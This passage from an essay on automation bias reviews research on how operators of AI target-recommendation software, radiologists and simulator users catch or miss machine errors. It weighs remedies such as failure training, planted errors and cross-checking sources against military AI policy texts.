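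Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if checking became easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting. This may be why radiologists at every level of experience followed false outputs less often when given explanations in the study by Pesapane and colleagues. A radiologist can compare the explanation with the image. For an operator, a close-up of the supposed launch tubes would probably be more useful than a paragraph on how the model weighs features, because the operator could see whether the tubes were there.

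A trial also has to compare how people treat right and wrong outputs, which the *Black Box Warfare* experiments on explanations did not do.

### Training with failures

Trainers can tell operators that the software makes mistakes or let them experience some. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, each of which took a mouse click to display.

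All the students learned that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it also missed two of ten faults during training. The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Mistake by the students | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
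| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Ordered the wrong repair after a false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Each group had about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A warning alone did little to prevent the first omission error. By the second missed alarm, the warned group had caught up, perhaps because they had learned the same lesson from the first.

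But practice with missed alarms did not protect students from a false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust the function that failed, not the whole machine. An operator who has practised with false "launcher" labels may therefore be no better at finding a launcher that the software has not marked.

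Most of the students who ordered the wrong repair had not looked at all the readings that could have exposed the false diagnosis, but about a fifth had. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* makes a similar distinction between "weak" automation bias, in which people don't consult contrary evidence that is easy to reach, and "strong" automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The students who had seen all the readings may have shown the strong form, or they may not have understood that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Training these students to look more often would not help in either case.

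Failure training gives operators no independent evidence. It worked in the simulator because students could always open the correct readings with one click. Students who had experienced missed alarms also worked harder, checking about a third more readings per minute while everything seemed normal. The researchers did not measure whether the training made students reject correct diagnoses.

Other kinds of training have had mixed results. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. Feedback meant to match the students' trust to the system's reliability did not help them recognise wrong advice. In another study, people who saw a system's weaknesses before its strengths made fewer errors but came to underestimate the system. In a study of hiring, telling people about possible errors led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for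 the decision did not.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft experiment's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. But only two staged failures reduced one kind of mistake from 80 to 18 percent, which is still a large benefit.

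### Planting known errors in the work

Training wears off, and real machine errors may be too rare to keep people alert. Airports face the same problem with weapons in luggage. Their X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag, a method called threat image projection. The screener then learns whether the threat was artificial, and the airport gets a record of how many inserted threats the screener found.

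A targeting unit could do something similar by occasionally replacing a correct label with a wrong one. The closest controlled evidence above comes from the spacecraft simulator, where a single missed alarm during the test may have made the warned students more watchful. However, the improvement could have another cause, because the faults differed each time and the study had no comparison group without the first missed alarm.

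Planted errors might work mainly by shifting the operator's decision criterion. In the earlier example, an operator with a *d′* of 1.6 reviews 1,000 labels, 10 of them wrong, and rejects so few that they catch only about 3 of the errors. Adding 40 planted errors would make wrong labels about five times as common. If the operator responded by rejecting 5 percent of correct labels instead of 2 percent, but was no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones, they would catch about 5 real errors instead of 3 and reject 50 correct labels instead of 20.

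The greater benefit of planting errors may be that a unit can measure how often its operators catch them. Accident files and war reports don't give the total number of errors, but a unit that plants errors knows how many there were. Pesapane and colleagues in effect did this when they falsified outputs. With 180 cases in each condition, the share of errors that radiologists followed can be estimated to within about 7 percentage points, if the cases are independent. A unit could also plant equal numbers of steady and flickering errors to test the main hypothesis about consistency on its own staff.

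The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. Changing only the label would leave a "launcher" with the map symbol of a truck, and operators who caught that mismatch might still miss an error in which everything matched. To have a fair chance of finding the errors, operators would also need access to some evidence that contradicts the label.

Mixing false data with real data is dangerous, as NORAD discovered in 1979 when a test scenario reached its live screens. If an airport screener stops a bag because of an artificial image of a knife, the airport loses a few seconds. But a false launcher could be reported to other command posts or lead to a strike before anyone revealed that it was a test. Planting errors in recorded footage that operators review alongside their live work would be safer, although they might learn to recognise the recordings.

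### Making the evidence easier to check

The most direct remedy is to give operators evidence from outside the output, but access alone may not be enough. The students in the spacecraft simulator had all the readings they needed, but on average looked at only 60 percent of the relevant ones before ordering a repair. Those who later caught the false diagnosis had been looking at 89 percent, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it.

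Users had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds, while the aid's diagnosis appeared without any action from them. According to Romeo and Conti, the review by Lyell and Coiera found that people are more likely to trust automation too much when verifying it is complicated. The review also concluded that holding people accountable is not enough, and that designers should reduce the mental work of checking.

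Another result in the same review comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who tested 199 people on a food-substitution task. Some had to make more effort before using the AI, for example by answering first, waiting for its suggestion or requesting it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received explanations, but liked the system less. This is compatible with Lyell and Coiera's finding, which concerns how hard it is to check an answer, whereas Buçinca and colleagues made it harder to accept one without thinking. Blind acceptance becomes less attractive both when accepting takes more effort and when checking takes less.

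Summaries can instead make people check less. In the hiring study, people checked less when a dashboard combined everything into one score than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality. Their decisions were no worse, so less checking does not always cause harm. But a single confidence figure beside a "launcher" label may discourage an operator from opening the infrared image, the radar track and the older satellite photo behind it.

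Organisations can also compare two sources automatically, so that nobody has to remember to check. In breast screening, when the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where further review settles it. Sossavi and colleagues describe ScreenTrustCAD, a trial by Dembrower and colleagues that replaced the second radiologist with AI. The change halved independent readings by radiologists and found about as many cancers as before, but arbitration increased by 38 percent. In another evaluation, by Marinovich and colleagues, arbitration rose by 11 percent unless the researchers adjusted the AI's threshold in advance.

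The operator's equivalent would be an alert when a radar or a second drone disagrees with the label. In the catch-rate formula, this would raise the chance that an operator consults the other source to nearly 100 percent. With the invented figures used earlier for steady labels, operators would catch 56 percent of errors instead of 11. They would also reject 7 percent of correct labels instead of 1.4, because the second source is sometimes wrong. In a batch of 1,000 labels with 10 errors, they would catch about 4 or 5 more errors and reject about 55 more correct labels. The alert would be worth having if a rejected label only led to another look, but not if the delay put people in danger.

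The comparison can expose only errors that the two sources don't share. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, makes this point about arbitration and recommends choosing an AI partly for how well it complements the people who work with it. A separate sensor usually costs more than any other remedy, and in war it may not be available when the operator needs it.

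### What official texts require

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive concerns weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly cover software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that the United States adopted this approach deliberately, and argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not make it safe. Human intervention sometimes makes things worse. For example, an F/A-18 pilot must keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a ship, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

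Under the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limitations, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias" (quoted in Kahn and colleagues). A May 2025 draft from the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons goes further and includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

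The trials support the Declaration's emphasis on training, but only for some kinds. Most of the students who received only a warning overlooked the first missed alarm, although a lecture on the software's limitations would seem to satisfy the Declaration's wording. Practice with actual failures worked much better, but it would have to include both false labels and missing ones, because experience with one did not carry over to the other.

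None of these passages requires independent evidence, a minimum review time or a measurement of how many errors operators catch. The UN draft comes closest with the word "detect", because to detect automation bias in a working unit, a military would need to know how often its operators accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. Planting errors is one of the few ways to find this out before a real error kills someone.
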